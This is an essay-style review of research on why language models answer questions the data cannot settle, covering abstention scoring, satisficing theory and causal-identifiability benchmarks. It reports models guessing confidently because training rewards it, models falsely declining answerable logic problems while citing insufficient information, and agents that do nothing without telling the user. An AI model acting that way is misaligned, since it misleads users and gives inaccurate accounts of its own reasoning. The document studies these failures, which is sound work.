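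Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because users differ in how confident they want a model to be before it answers. If the instructions don't state the penalty, no single model will be best for everyone, since a cautious model will suit some users and a bold one will suit others. A stated penalty lets the same model adjust, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*. Researchers can test for it by raising the penalty and checking whether the model declines more of the questions it would have got wrong.

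### How scoring could shape a model

The scoring argument can explain what models do only if leaderboard scores influence how developers build them.

Scoring can affect how models answer through selection, because developers compare versions of a model on popular benchmarks and release the ones that do well. Accuracy can be a misleading basis for that choice, as a comparison in OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues shows. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

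WildBench is only a weak exception among the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could easily include an honest "I don't know."

The other, more direct route is for developers to use a benchmark's marking rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. Ravikumar describes how this works with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a common training method called GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above average and everything else scores 0.25 below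 it. An "I don't know" is therefore discouraged exactly as much as a wrong number. If all eight attempts fail, none is encouraged or discouraged, so the model doesn't learn to decline the problems it can't solve either.

Some experimental results fit this account. Errors fell sharply when Arora and colleagues gave partial credit for declining. The reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied typically identified the missing information but answered anyway, as we'd expect if they had learned that declining isn't rewarded.

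Agents face a similar incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company, which compares AI models, tests agents on long professional tasks. The agent has a tool for abandoning a task. Its instructions list missing inputs as a reason to use the tool, but also call for making reasonable assumptions when needed and recording them. On the company's legal benchmark, an abandoned task scores zero, as does one with a serious hallucination. This scoring is fair if every task can be completed, but an agent gains nothing by abandoning one.

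### Tests that penalise errors

Benchmark designers have started to act on the criticism. The most prominent example is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its launch statement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), says that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. It also acknowledges that attempts that might fail are useful in some settings, such as writing new software. A programmer can test code by running it, whereas a reader often can't tell an invented fact from a real one.

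The original benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models had to answer from memory. The main score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *L* was 1. Before each question, the instructions told the model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong.

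In the first results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. No model came close to declining every question, and all but one attempted at least 65% of them. The models mostly guessed, even though their instructions already told them to prefer declining to answering wrongly.

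However, the instructions and the scoring don't quite match. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, but most people wouldn't call 55% "confident". A model that followed the instruction literally and answered only when it was more than 90% sure would score lower than it could. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, avoids this problem by not telling the products how they will be scored. It sets the penalty at 4 afterwards and measures how the products behave as shipped. That is closer to what customers experience, but it doesn't show whether a product *could* follow a stricter rule.

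Scores have since risen sharply. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It must have got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Most of its lead comes from knowing more. Google's models have instead changed in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't get a question right. In late 2025, the news site The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro did so 88% of the time. For two of the Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, the figure is now 4%.

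The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%. It seems a developer can very quickly change how often a model guesses. That fits the scoring view, although the published scores don't show what Google changed. A low figure doesn't make a model useful, since a program that always declined would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%.

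Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong answers counts for 5%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. If it guesses at the other 50 and gets 10 right, it earns 6 points for accuracy and none for avoiding wrong answers, because it got the remaining 40 wrong instead of declining them. If it declines the other 50, it earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong answers, for a total of 10. But the index also includes a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for declining.

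Rewarding models for declining requires deciding what counts as a decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models would hold back when they should. In 17.8% of the cases that called for holding back, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. Counting it as a success would have raised one model's main score by 24.1 percentage points and changed the ranking. Either choice is defensible, but a developer who trained on the lenient version could end up with agents that do nothing and don't tell the user why.

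### Errors a model doesn't suspect

AA-Omniscience tests gaps in what a model knows. The scoring argument is strongest for these gaps, because a model that has only partly learned a date often has some internal sign of doubt, and a penalty for wrong answers encourages it to act on that doubt. The argument is harder to apply to invisible gaps in data.

Suppose a model answers questions about tables like the clinic's short one, with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer. It is 90% confident because the columns are full and the division is easy, but it is right only 40% of the time because rows are missing. At 90% confidence, its expected score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.6 points per question. It answers because its confidence is well above the 75% threshold, and its actual average is 0.4 − 3 × 0.6, or −1.4 points per question.

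A stated penalty can't prevent an error the model makes with high confidence. The model has followed the rule, but the rule depends on the model's confidence, which is wrong.

A larger penalty doesn't fix this either. A model that is 90% confident will decline to answer only if *L* is more than 9. But it would then also decline every *answerable* question on which it was 90% confident, which would remove a lot of good answers along with the bad ones. Something similar happened to Gemma 4 under the strictest instructions in the video test.

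A penalty in training works differently because it depends on the model's actual scores. If answering from tables of this kind loses 1.4 points on average and declining loses nothing, training will favour declining, however confident the model was at the start. This helps only if the model can tell these tables from the ones that do settle the question, and if the answer key marks the bad answers as wrong.

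If whoever wrote the answer key calculated 80% from the same incomplete table, training rewards the error and no penalty applies. If the correct answer in the key is "cannot be determined", declining earns the full point, even under plain binary marking. The proof that abstaining is never optimal assumes that every abstention scores zero, so it doesn't cover questions where declining is the right answer. When data is missing, the answer in the key can therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

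Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error is limited to what a grader can judge from the prompt and the response, which excludes cases that depend on hidden context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The clinic's table would raise the same problem if it had no note and the user asked only what share of "patients" benefited, because nothing in the prompt would then show that 600 of them didn't reply.

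A more basic objection is that the video test used the same question format, "unclear" option and instructions for every set of frames, yet most open models declined much more often when the frames showed neither action than when they showed one. Format and scoring may explain why models answer too often in general, but on their own they don't explain why models treat these two kinds of gap so differently.

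### Cheap labels for visible gaps

Defenders of the scoring view can reasonably reply that past rewards for the two kinds of gap may have differed, even if the current test scores them the same way. Visible gaps are easy to label. A programmer can blank out a cell in a complete table, ask for its value and record "missing" as the right answer, and can repeat this a million times without anyone needing to think about statistics. If developers have trained models on examples like these, the models will have been rewarded for declining at blanks, but perhaps very little for declining when a table looks complete.

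Invisible gaps are easy to create, since deleting 600 rows takes no more effort than blanking 600 cells. Labelling them is harder, because the right label depends on which patients the question covers and, if the user wants an estimate, on why the missing patients didn't reply. Someone who builds the dataset from scratch can know these things, but someone labelling tables found on the internet usually can't and is likely to accept the obvious calculation as correct.

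One benchmark that Kalai and colleagues mention offers some support for this view. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people fleeing a bombing, a Christian or a Muslim, probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. BBQ is one of the few well-known tests that have given credit for declining for years. In the AbstentionBench results for newer models, questions about stereotypes had some of the highest rates of correct declining. Developers also have other reasons to train models carefully on stereotypes, so the match is only suggestive.

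Other results fit the reply less well. Deleting the patient's details from a medical question is also easy and requires no expert labelling, but some models in AbstentionBench declined almost none of those questions. Altered maths problems are nearly as easy to make, and newer models still answered about a third of them. Developers may not have labelled every gap that was easy to label, and they rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

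The reply does make predictions that researchers can test without seeing that data. If past rewards fully explain the behavior, rewarding a model for declining at invisible gaps should work about as well as rewarding it for declining at visible ones, given equally accurate labels. And if models have learned to decline at particular marks, such as blanks and error messages, more training on those marks should do little to make them decline when a table only looks complete.

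## The view that models take the easiest acceptable response

Another explanation is that a model gives whichever acceptable response takes the least work. The easiest reply is to say the value is missing when a column is blank, and to calculate an answer when the table looks complete. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means giving the first acceptable response instead of working out the best one. Unlike the format view, this explanation offers a reason why a model might decline a question in one case and answer the same question in the other.

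### Four steps and the ways to skimp on them

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. People interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgement, and report the judgement as an answer.

Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) considered what people do when answering well would take substantial effort. His later review, *Survey Research* (1999), describes a range of shortcuts. In *weak satisficing*, people go through all four steps but carelessly, perhaps settling on the first reasonable option in a list. In *strong satisficing*, they skip recall and judgement altogether. They look for a hint in the wording of the question and, if they find none, pick an answer arbitrarily.

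Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Motivation depends partly on how much the topic matters to the respondent, whether they think the survey will be useful, and how tired they are.

The theory explained some conflicting results about the order of answer options. Some studies had found that people favoured the first options, others that they favoured the last, and others no effect. *Survey Research* groups the studies by how the options were presented. When people read the list themselves, every order effect favoured the first options, where a hurried reader starts. When an interviewer read the list aloud, nearly all the effects favoured the last ones, which listeners had heard most recently. The effects were also stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and a 1927 study found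 that they grew as questions became harder and respondents got tired.

The clinic's question is easy to get wrong at the judgement step. The numbers are easy to find in the short table, but connecting them takes more effort, and someone who doesn't make that effort will do the division and stop.

The interpretation step can go wrong too. Krosnick notes that when a question has several possible meanings, listeners seem to pick one and reconsider only if it leads to an implausible result. "All patients" can easily be read as "all patients in the table", and because 80% is a plausible success rate, nothing prompts reconsideration.

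### When declining is the lazy response

Krosnick's list of shortcuts also includes saying "don't know", a safe answer that spares people the work of forming a view. He objects to no-opinion filters for this reason.

Krosnick and a dozen colleagues tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). One colleague, Stanley Presser, had co-run the 1980 study of obscure bills. The team compared questions with and without a no-opinion option in nine experiments across three household surveys.

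The option appealed most to the people the theory predicts would satisfice. Less educated respondents chose it more often, as did people who put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often for questions late in the survey, when they were presumably more tired, and when they answered in secret instead of aloud to an interviewer.

Krosnick and colleagues then checked whether offering the option improved the remaining answers. If it screens out people with no opinion, those answers should be more stable when researchers repeat the question later, and should change more sensibly when researchers alter a relevant part of it. The study found neither improvement, so offering the option may simply have discarded some real opinions.

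Defenders of filters can reasonably reply that less educated people may have fewer settled opinions on some topics, so a filter should screen them out. People who answer in secret may find it easier to admit ignorance because nobody is there to judge them, as Converse's account of non-attitudes would predict. Stable answers aren't necessarily informed, since someone who guesses from party loyalty will probably make the same guess next year.

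A later study of people who answered several surveys in the same panel, *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, doesn't resolve this. Young and less educated people again gave more "don't know" answers, but the study concluded that cognitive ability probably doesn't predict who will answer badly from one survey to the next.

The two sides may also be right about different questions. Nobody holds an opinion on an imaginary law, so a filter screens out no real opinions there. On a familiar issue, a person might form an opinion after ten seconds of thought, and a filter lets them skip the thinking. The clinic's missing share is like the imaginary law, because it can't be worked out from the table. A long logic puzzle is more like the familiar issue, because anyone who does the work can find the answer.

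A model that declines at every blank cell may have checked whether the blank matters, or it may just have learned that "the data is missing" is a safe thing to write near a blank. The only way to find out which is to ask it questions that can be answered despite the blank.

### An "Unknown" option on questions that have answers

*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) directly compares models to satisficing survey respondents, since both can give adequate-looking answers without much engagement. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments most relevant to declining to answer in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and have since revised the paper with newer models.

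The researchers used 1,000 logic problems from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion that the facts either prove or disprove. The FLD problems are strings of computer-generated nonsense that take up to 20 steps to solve. People wrote the FOLIO problems, which are shorter and read more naturally. Three models first chose between "True" and "False". The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third choice, although it was never correct.

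On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The table shows the results for each model. The columns for wrong answers cover every reply that was neither correct nor a decline, including a handful of unusable ones.

| Model and problem set | Correct, no "Unknown" | Correct, with "Unknown" | Declined | Wrong, no "Unknown" | Wrong, with "Unknown" |
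|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 38.1 | 7.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 23.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 5.4 |

(Ling and colleagues reached these models through a partner company that runs its own copies, and they warn that the copies perform very differently from the public versions. The figures may not match what an ordinary user would see.)

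These problems have no missing information, so every decline was false. In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models whether they had declined because the problem was too hard or because the information was insufficient. Although the failure was in the models' own reasoning, 94.6% to 100% of their answers cited insufficient information.

Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. Across four tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with the logic problems, because GPT-5.4-nano declined only 5.6% of the multiple-choice reasoning questions even though it got only about half of them right. Answer letters don't explain it either, because relabelling the logic problems' choices as A, B and C changed little.

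Satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable response, may explain the difference. If a model is given four written options, one of them will usually look good enough. But it can't choose between "True" and "False" until it has worked through the proof, so "Unknown" is the first response it can justify. *Survey Research* describes the same habit in people, who generally pick a listed answer even when the best one is missing and they are free to volunteer it.

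*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested models by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice questions and telling the models they could reply that none was right. They still picked a listed option in 12% to 97.5% of replies, depending on the model.

### Were the declines lazy or sensible?

Ling and colleagues argue that many of the declines don't reflect real uncertainty. When they asked the declined problems again without the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% right.

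The 66% is less damning than it sounds, because random guessing would get 50%. If a model gets a share *a* of the answers without guessing and guesses the rest, it will get *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 right. Setting this equal to 66% gives an *a* of about 32%, which the researchers acknowledge in an appendix. Some of that 32% may be due to the follow-up itself, which told the models to pay more attention, assured them that the problem could be solved and showed them their earlier attempt.

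The main results allow a check without that help. If models declined only problems they had a 50% chance of guessing right, declining 34.5% of the problems would lower accuracy by about 17 points. The actual drop was 19.8 points. Assuming the option to decline didn't affect the problems the models still answered, they would have got about 57% of the declined problems right on the first try. By the same formula, they could have solved about one in seven of the declined problems without guessing.

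Most of GPT-5.4-nano's declines on FLD look to me like a sensible response to difficulty, even though the stated reason was wrong. The paper presents these results as its clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more problems (69.4%) than it had previously solved (61.9%). But a model that knew only 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 62% right. When the researchers asked again about the problems it had declined, it got 52.5% right, barely better than chance.

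The option also prevented many errors. The average share of wrong answers fell by about 14.7 percentage points, from about 21% to 6%, while the share of correct answers fell by 19.8 points. If answers are scored like an exam, with one point for each correct answer, the option raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.35 points. Errors in medicine would often warrant a penalty larger than that.

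The declines are still inaccurate reports about the data, and even one needless decline in seven is a real problem. But the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on 600 similar problems whose facts did leave the conclusion open, so they weren't choosing it blindly.

### What the random words show

One experiment replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", and the rate never changed by more than 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models decline because an extra option is present, whatever that option is called.

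The prompts suggest a simpler reading. On FLD, the question still included the phrase "true, false, or undetermined", but the permitted answers were True, False and Cerulean. A reader would assume that "Cerulean" stood for "undetermined". The experiment shows that the models could work out what an odd label meant, but not that they would pick any third option. Testing that would require removing "undetermined" from the question as well.

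Models may still be declining in response to surface cues, which are features of the input that often accompanied declining in training. The word "undetermined" or a blank cell could be such a cue. But these results can't show whether models learned to react to the word "undetermined" or correctly understood the instructions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues instead that models decide whether to answer based on their own confidence. In its experiment, models were given 1,000 questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. The analysis related abstaining to confidence while controlling for each question's difficulty, topic and structure, in case models had simply learned which kinds of question to avoid.

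The two accounts are compatible. Confidence could determine which questions a model declines, while the prompt and the model's training determine how much doubt is enough for it to decline. The Arctic science test shows how much training can matter. When the correct answer was present, Wilcox and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained least often and ChatGPT Astra most often, though both come from OpenAI. Abstaining took the same effort for each model, so ease can't explain the difference.

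### Inside the model

Ling and colleagues also looked for where in a model the "Unknown" answer arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. A technique called the *logit lens* converts a middle layer's results into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, which gives a rough picture of what the model would output if it stopped there.

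They applied it to three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model with 33 layers to read. When the prompt offered "Unknown", the probability of that answer rose sharply only in the last eight layers. By the final layer, its log-probability relative to the other two answers had risen by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers infer that the model reaches the right answer in its middle layers and that a habit learned in instruction tuning then overrides it.

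The evidence for an override is weaker than it seems. The comparison prompt told the model to reply only with "PROVED" or "DISPROVED", and instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions. "Unknown" should therefore be extremely unlikely under that prompt and much more likely once the prompt allows it. The researchers also acknowledge that their probe didn't look for the correct answer in the middle layers.

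A separate language model judged which conclusion each piece of the models' written reasoning supported. On the problems the models declined, 40.6% of the reasoning supported the correct answer and 37.4% supported the opposite one, roughly an even split. This doesn't show that the models had usually found the correct answer before declining.

One of their examples fits satisficing better than an override. The conclusion to check was "Kendra is presidential", which follows if a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness". Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano chained five facts and proved it. With the option, it noted that the greenbottle was not directly stated to be a thirstiness, and stopped. It could have derived the missing link, but it had already found a reason to decline. If this is typical, the option affects how long a model searches as well as what it finally writes.

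### Which models over-decline

Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 models at four sizes to see where the habit comes from. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and false declines. On FLD, false declines rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, tuning still raised accuracy but had little effect on how often the models declined.

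The researchers' explanation is that training examples don't show why an answer is "unknown". One example might have that answer because the facts were insufficient, and another because the problem was too hard. A small model therefore learns that "unknown" is often acceptable when the work gets difficult. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't have the training examples to check.

Models declined more often on harder problems, with a correlation of 0.32 between declining and the number of steps in the FLD proofs. Krosnick's theory predicts that difficulty leads to shortcuts and that ability protects against them, so the results for difficulty and model size both fit the theory. But a model is also more likely to be wrong on a long proof, so one that declined when unsure would show the same pattern.

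Training can also make models decline multiple-choice questions too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had answers. A small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, chose it for 7.1% of the science questions. After *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, the model chose it for 86.5%, and adding the option cut its accuracy by 49 points. Other kinds of further training lowered the rate, in one case to 1.5%. What counts as an acceptable response seems to depend heavily on training, even when the options stay the same.

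### What effort could mean for a model

Krosnick's theory is about people who get tired and bored. A model doesn't get tired, and writing "80%" takes it no more work than writing "the table doesn't give this figure". To apply the theory to models, we need something to stand in for effort.

The length of a model's reasoning is the obvious candidate for a measure of its effort. Some models seem to give up on hard problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave three reasoning models puzzles of increasing complexity. Their reasoning got longer up to a point and then shorter, even though they were well below their token limits. *RELIC* (2025), which asked models whether strings of symbols obeyed a given grammar, found a similar decline and called it "quiet quitting". As the task got harder, models stopped applying sound methods and guessed. Newer models can do this too. In *Measuring Progress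 in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on its failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest.

Other results count against this view. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 25 models and found that they worked longer on the answers they got wrong, using 23% more tokens on average than for right answers, and 86% more in GPT-5's case. Length is also a poor measure of care. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between token count and how efficiently the reasoning reached its conclusion.

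A model's effort is also very different from human motivation because users can set its level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents on high settings used far more tokens even on tasks they could solve on low settings. A person trying to save effort would stop once the task was done. If lack of effort were the main reason that models answer through gaps, longer reasoning should reliably help, but in the text experiments it mostly didn't.

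Effort could instead refer to pressure during training. A developer might penalise long replies, or reward a quick calculation as much as a careful one. Training would then favour the shorter route to a reward, and the model would keep using it later, even when nothing in the current conversation penalised effort. This pressure can also favour declining, as it did when Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised needless reasoning, because declining was the shorter route once a model had noticed a gap.

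A third possibility is that a model repeats what training rewarded, declining when values are missing and calculating when the columns are full. From the outside this looks just like satisficing, even though the model isn't saving effort.

### Explanation or description

If models took the easiest acceptable response for the same reasons as people, they should show the other symptoms. One is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. It tested models on more than 37,975 variations of questions and found that in English they tended to answer "no".

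*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also summarises *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), which tested nine older models for acquiescence, order effects and another survey bias, and found that they generally didn't follow the human patterns. Position mattered little in the logic problems, where moving "Unknown" to the first, second or third place changed the rate of declining by at most 4.1 points.

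These results count against applying the whole human theory to models, but a looser version could still hold, in which models stop at the first response that passes some learned test of acceptability. This version can fit almost any result, because whether a model declines or answers, its response can be called the easiest one afterward. A defender can say that open models in the video test passed over "unclear" because a visible action supplied an easier answer, but this would be more convincing as a prediction made before the test.

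One way to test this view is to change the amount of work without changing the gap. Suppose the clinic's 400 replies were scattered across 20 files with inconsistent spellings of "yes". The missing 600 patients would be just as invisible, but calculating the 80% figure would take more work. If models take the easiest acceptable response, they should decline more often than they do with the tidy table. If they react to learned cues, the extra work should make little difference, but an irrelevant column full of blanks should make them decline more.

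Calling a response satisficing also implies that more effort could have produced a better one. Krosnick's respondents could have formed an opinion if they had tried harder, and GPT-5.4-nano could prove that Kendra was presidential. With the clinic's short table, trying harder helps only if the model thinks to ask who is missing from it, and a model could recheck the division many times without asking that.

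## The view that invisible gaps need an inference models do not make

Models may answer through invisible gaps because those gaps are harder to detect. To find one, a model has to work out that something is missing from data in which nothing looks wrong, and most models don't do that reliably. The format and effort explanations instead assume that a model could easily decline if the question, the rewards or the amount of work were different.

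### A four-step check

Suppose a table lists every restaurant open in a town today, with its age and annual profit. The older restaurants earn more. The owner of a new restaurant asks whether her profits will grow as the business ages. Every column is full and the obvious answer is yes. Finding the problem takes four steps:

1. Ask how the cases got into the data. These restaurants are in the table because they are still open.
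2. Name a process that could have kept others out. Restaurants that make no money tend to close.
3. Build a second world that would yield the same table. In one world, restaurants earn more as they age. In another, no restaurant's profit ever changes, but the weak ones close, so the old ones that remain are the strong ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes. The owner's profits grow in the first world and stay flat in the second, so the table can't settle her question.

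The last step keeps a model from using the check to decline every question. If the owner had asked for the average profit of restaurants open today, the answer would be the same in both worlds, and declining would be a mistake.

A blank cell makes these four steps unnecessary. If one restaurant's profit is blank, a reader already knows that the restaurant exists and that its profit could be anything. The closed restaurants are missing from the table entirely, so nothing in it prompts a reader to take even the first step. A model can also fail at any step, so one that managed each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all four only 66% of the time.

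This view offers a simple reason why models treat the two kinds of gap differently, and it would apply even to a model that was rewarded fairly and used its full ability. It doesn't explain why models sometimes answer through visible gaps, as some did when AbstentionBench removed information from medical questions.

### People overlook what they weren't shown

In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke studied how people handle this kind of inference. Participants estimated the average of several random numbers and earned more for accurate estimates. They first guessed from one number, and a computer then showed them some of the others, favouring those that agreed with the guess. The participants knew about this selection.

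A simple version shows the correction participants needed to make. Suppose there are six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the computer shows only those above 100. A participant sees 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. The three hidden numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70, and the best estimate of the overall average is 100.

A substantial share of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Further experiments suggested that many of them never thought of the hidden numbers. Participants made the error less often when the experiment drew their attention to those numbers or when the calculation was simpler. Many could evidently correct for the hidden numbers once they thought of them.

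The psychologist Klaus Fiedler had described a similar error in *Beware of Samples!* (2000). He argued that people often judge the sample in front of them fairly accurately but fail to correct for how it arose. In one set of experiments, participants drew record cards to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Those who drew from cards sorted by test result did quite well. Those who drew from cards sorted by diagnosis saw far more cancer cases than they would have by chance, and greatly overestimated the risk.

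If 1% of women have cancer, and a test flags 80% of them and 9.6% of the rest, a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. In a sample with equal numbers of women with and without cancer, about 89% of those who test positive would have it. Fiedler's participants had drawn the cards themselves, so they had the information they needed to spot this distortion.

These experiments make the view plausible for models but can't establish it, because a language model, unlike most of the participants, has been trained on many textbooks that warn against these errors.

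### Irrigation and erosion

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether AI agents can recognise when data don't identify a causal effect. Each task has a story about how several variables affect one another, and many tasks also have a table of data. The data came from equations hidden from the agents, so the researchers knew which effects the agents could work out. If an effect wasn't identifiable, the correct response was to decline, and the questions said how.

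In one story, farmers in a dry region receive an irrigation subsidy. A farmer irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and the soil below the field is permeable, so that water passes through it easily. Irrigation increases soil erosion, while permeable soil reduces it. Economists know the subsidy, whether each field was irrigated and how much it eroded, but they can't observe permeability. The question is which variables an analyst must leave out when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The correct response is that no analysis of these data can identify the effect.

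To see why, imagine that half the fields have permeable soil, and that half the fields of each soil type get a high subsidy. The erosion figures here are invented.

| Field | Share of all fields | Irrigated? | Erosion (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable, high subsidy | 25% | Yes | 3 |
| Permeable, low subsidy | 25% | No | 1 |
| Impermeable, either subsidy | 50% | No | 4 |

Irrigated fields lose 3 tons on average, and so do the rest, since (25 × 1 + 50 × 4) ÷ 75 = 3. Irrigation therefore seems harmless, although it tripled erosion on the permeable fields. The comparison fails because soil type affects both irrigation and erosion. An analyst would normally fix this by comparing fields with the same soil, but nobody recorded the soil type.

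The subsidy seems to offer a way around the problem because it changes who irrigates and affects erosion in no other way. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. Fields with a high subsidy lose 3.5 tons on average and those with a low subsidy lose 2.5, a difference of 1 ton. Only half the fields respond to the subsidy, so irrigation must increase the loss on those fields by 2 tons on average.

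That figure is right for permeable fields, but the question is about all fields. Farmers never irrigate the impermeable ones, so no row shows what irrigation would do there. If irrigation would add 2 tons on those fields, the average effect across all fields is 2 tons. If it would add 6, the average is 4, but the table would be the same either way.

The story identifies soil permeability as unobserved and describes what it affects, which covers the first two steps of the check. An agent only has to take the last two, so this gap is less hidden than the clinic's missing patients.

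Even so, seven of the twelve models gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts. They concluded that no set of variables was suitable for adjustment but that the effect was identifiable anyway. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly declined every time.

### How often models declined

Leban and colleagues gave all twelve models two exams, three times each. One exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published causal studies, and the other has 200 harder tasks.

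Some tasks asked agents only to list which variables in a story affect which others. Agents got this completely right in 606 of 612 attempts on the first exam, so they had little trouble understanding the stories. They varied much more in how well they recognised which effects the data could identify.

The table's first column of figures covers identifiable questions that graders could mark as right or wrong. The decline rates are averages of the published figures for each question type, weighted by the number of questions.

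| Model | Identifiable questions right, first exam (%) | Non-identifiable questions declined, first exam (%) | Non-identifiable questions declined, hard exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 77 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 60 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98 | 56 | 80 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98 | 54 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82 | 52 | 85 |
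| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98 | 50 | 90 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96 | 46 | 76 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 90 | 44 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 96 | 35 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 31 | 44 |

On the first exam, several models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly declined only about half of the others. That exam has just 16 non-identifiable questions, though, so each one is worth about 6 percentage points. The hard exam has 56, and a typical model there declined about three quarters. (Claude Fable 5.1's results on the first exam also suffered from its provider's safety filters, which blocked some of the stories.)

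GPT-6 Astra is the clear exception. It declined all 56 non-identifiable questions on the hard exam in all three runs, and it wrongly declined an identifiable question only once in 900 attempts across both exams. At least one model can therefore make this inference almost perfectly when a story describes the missing variable.

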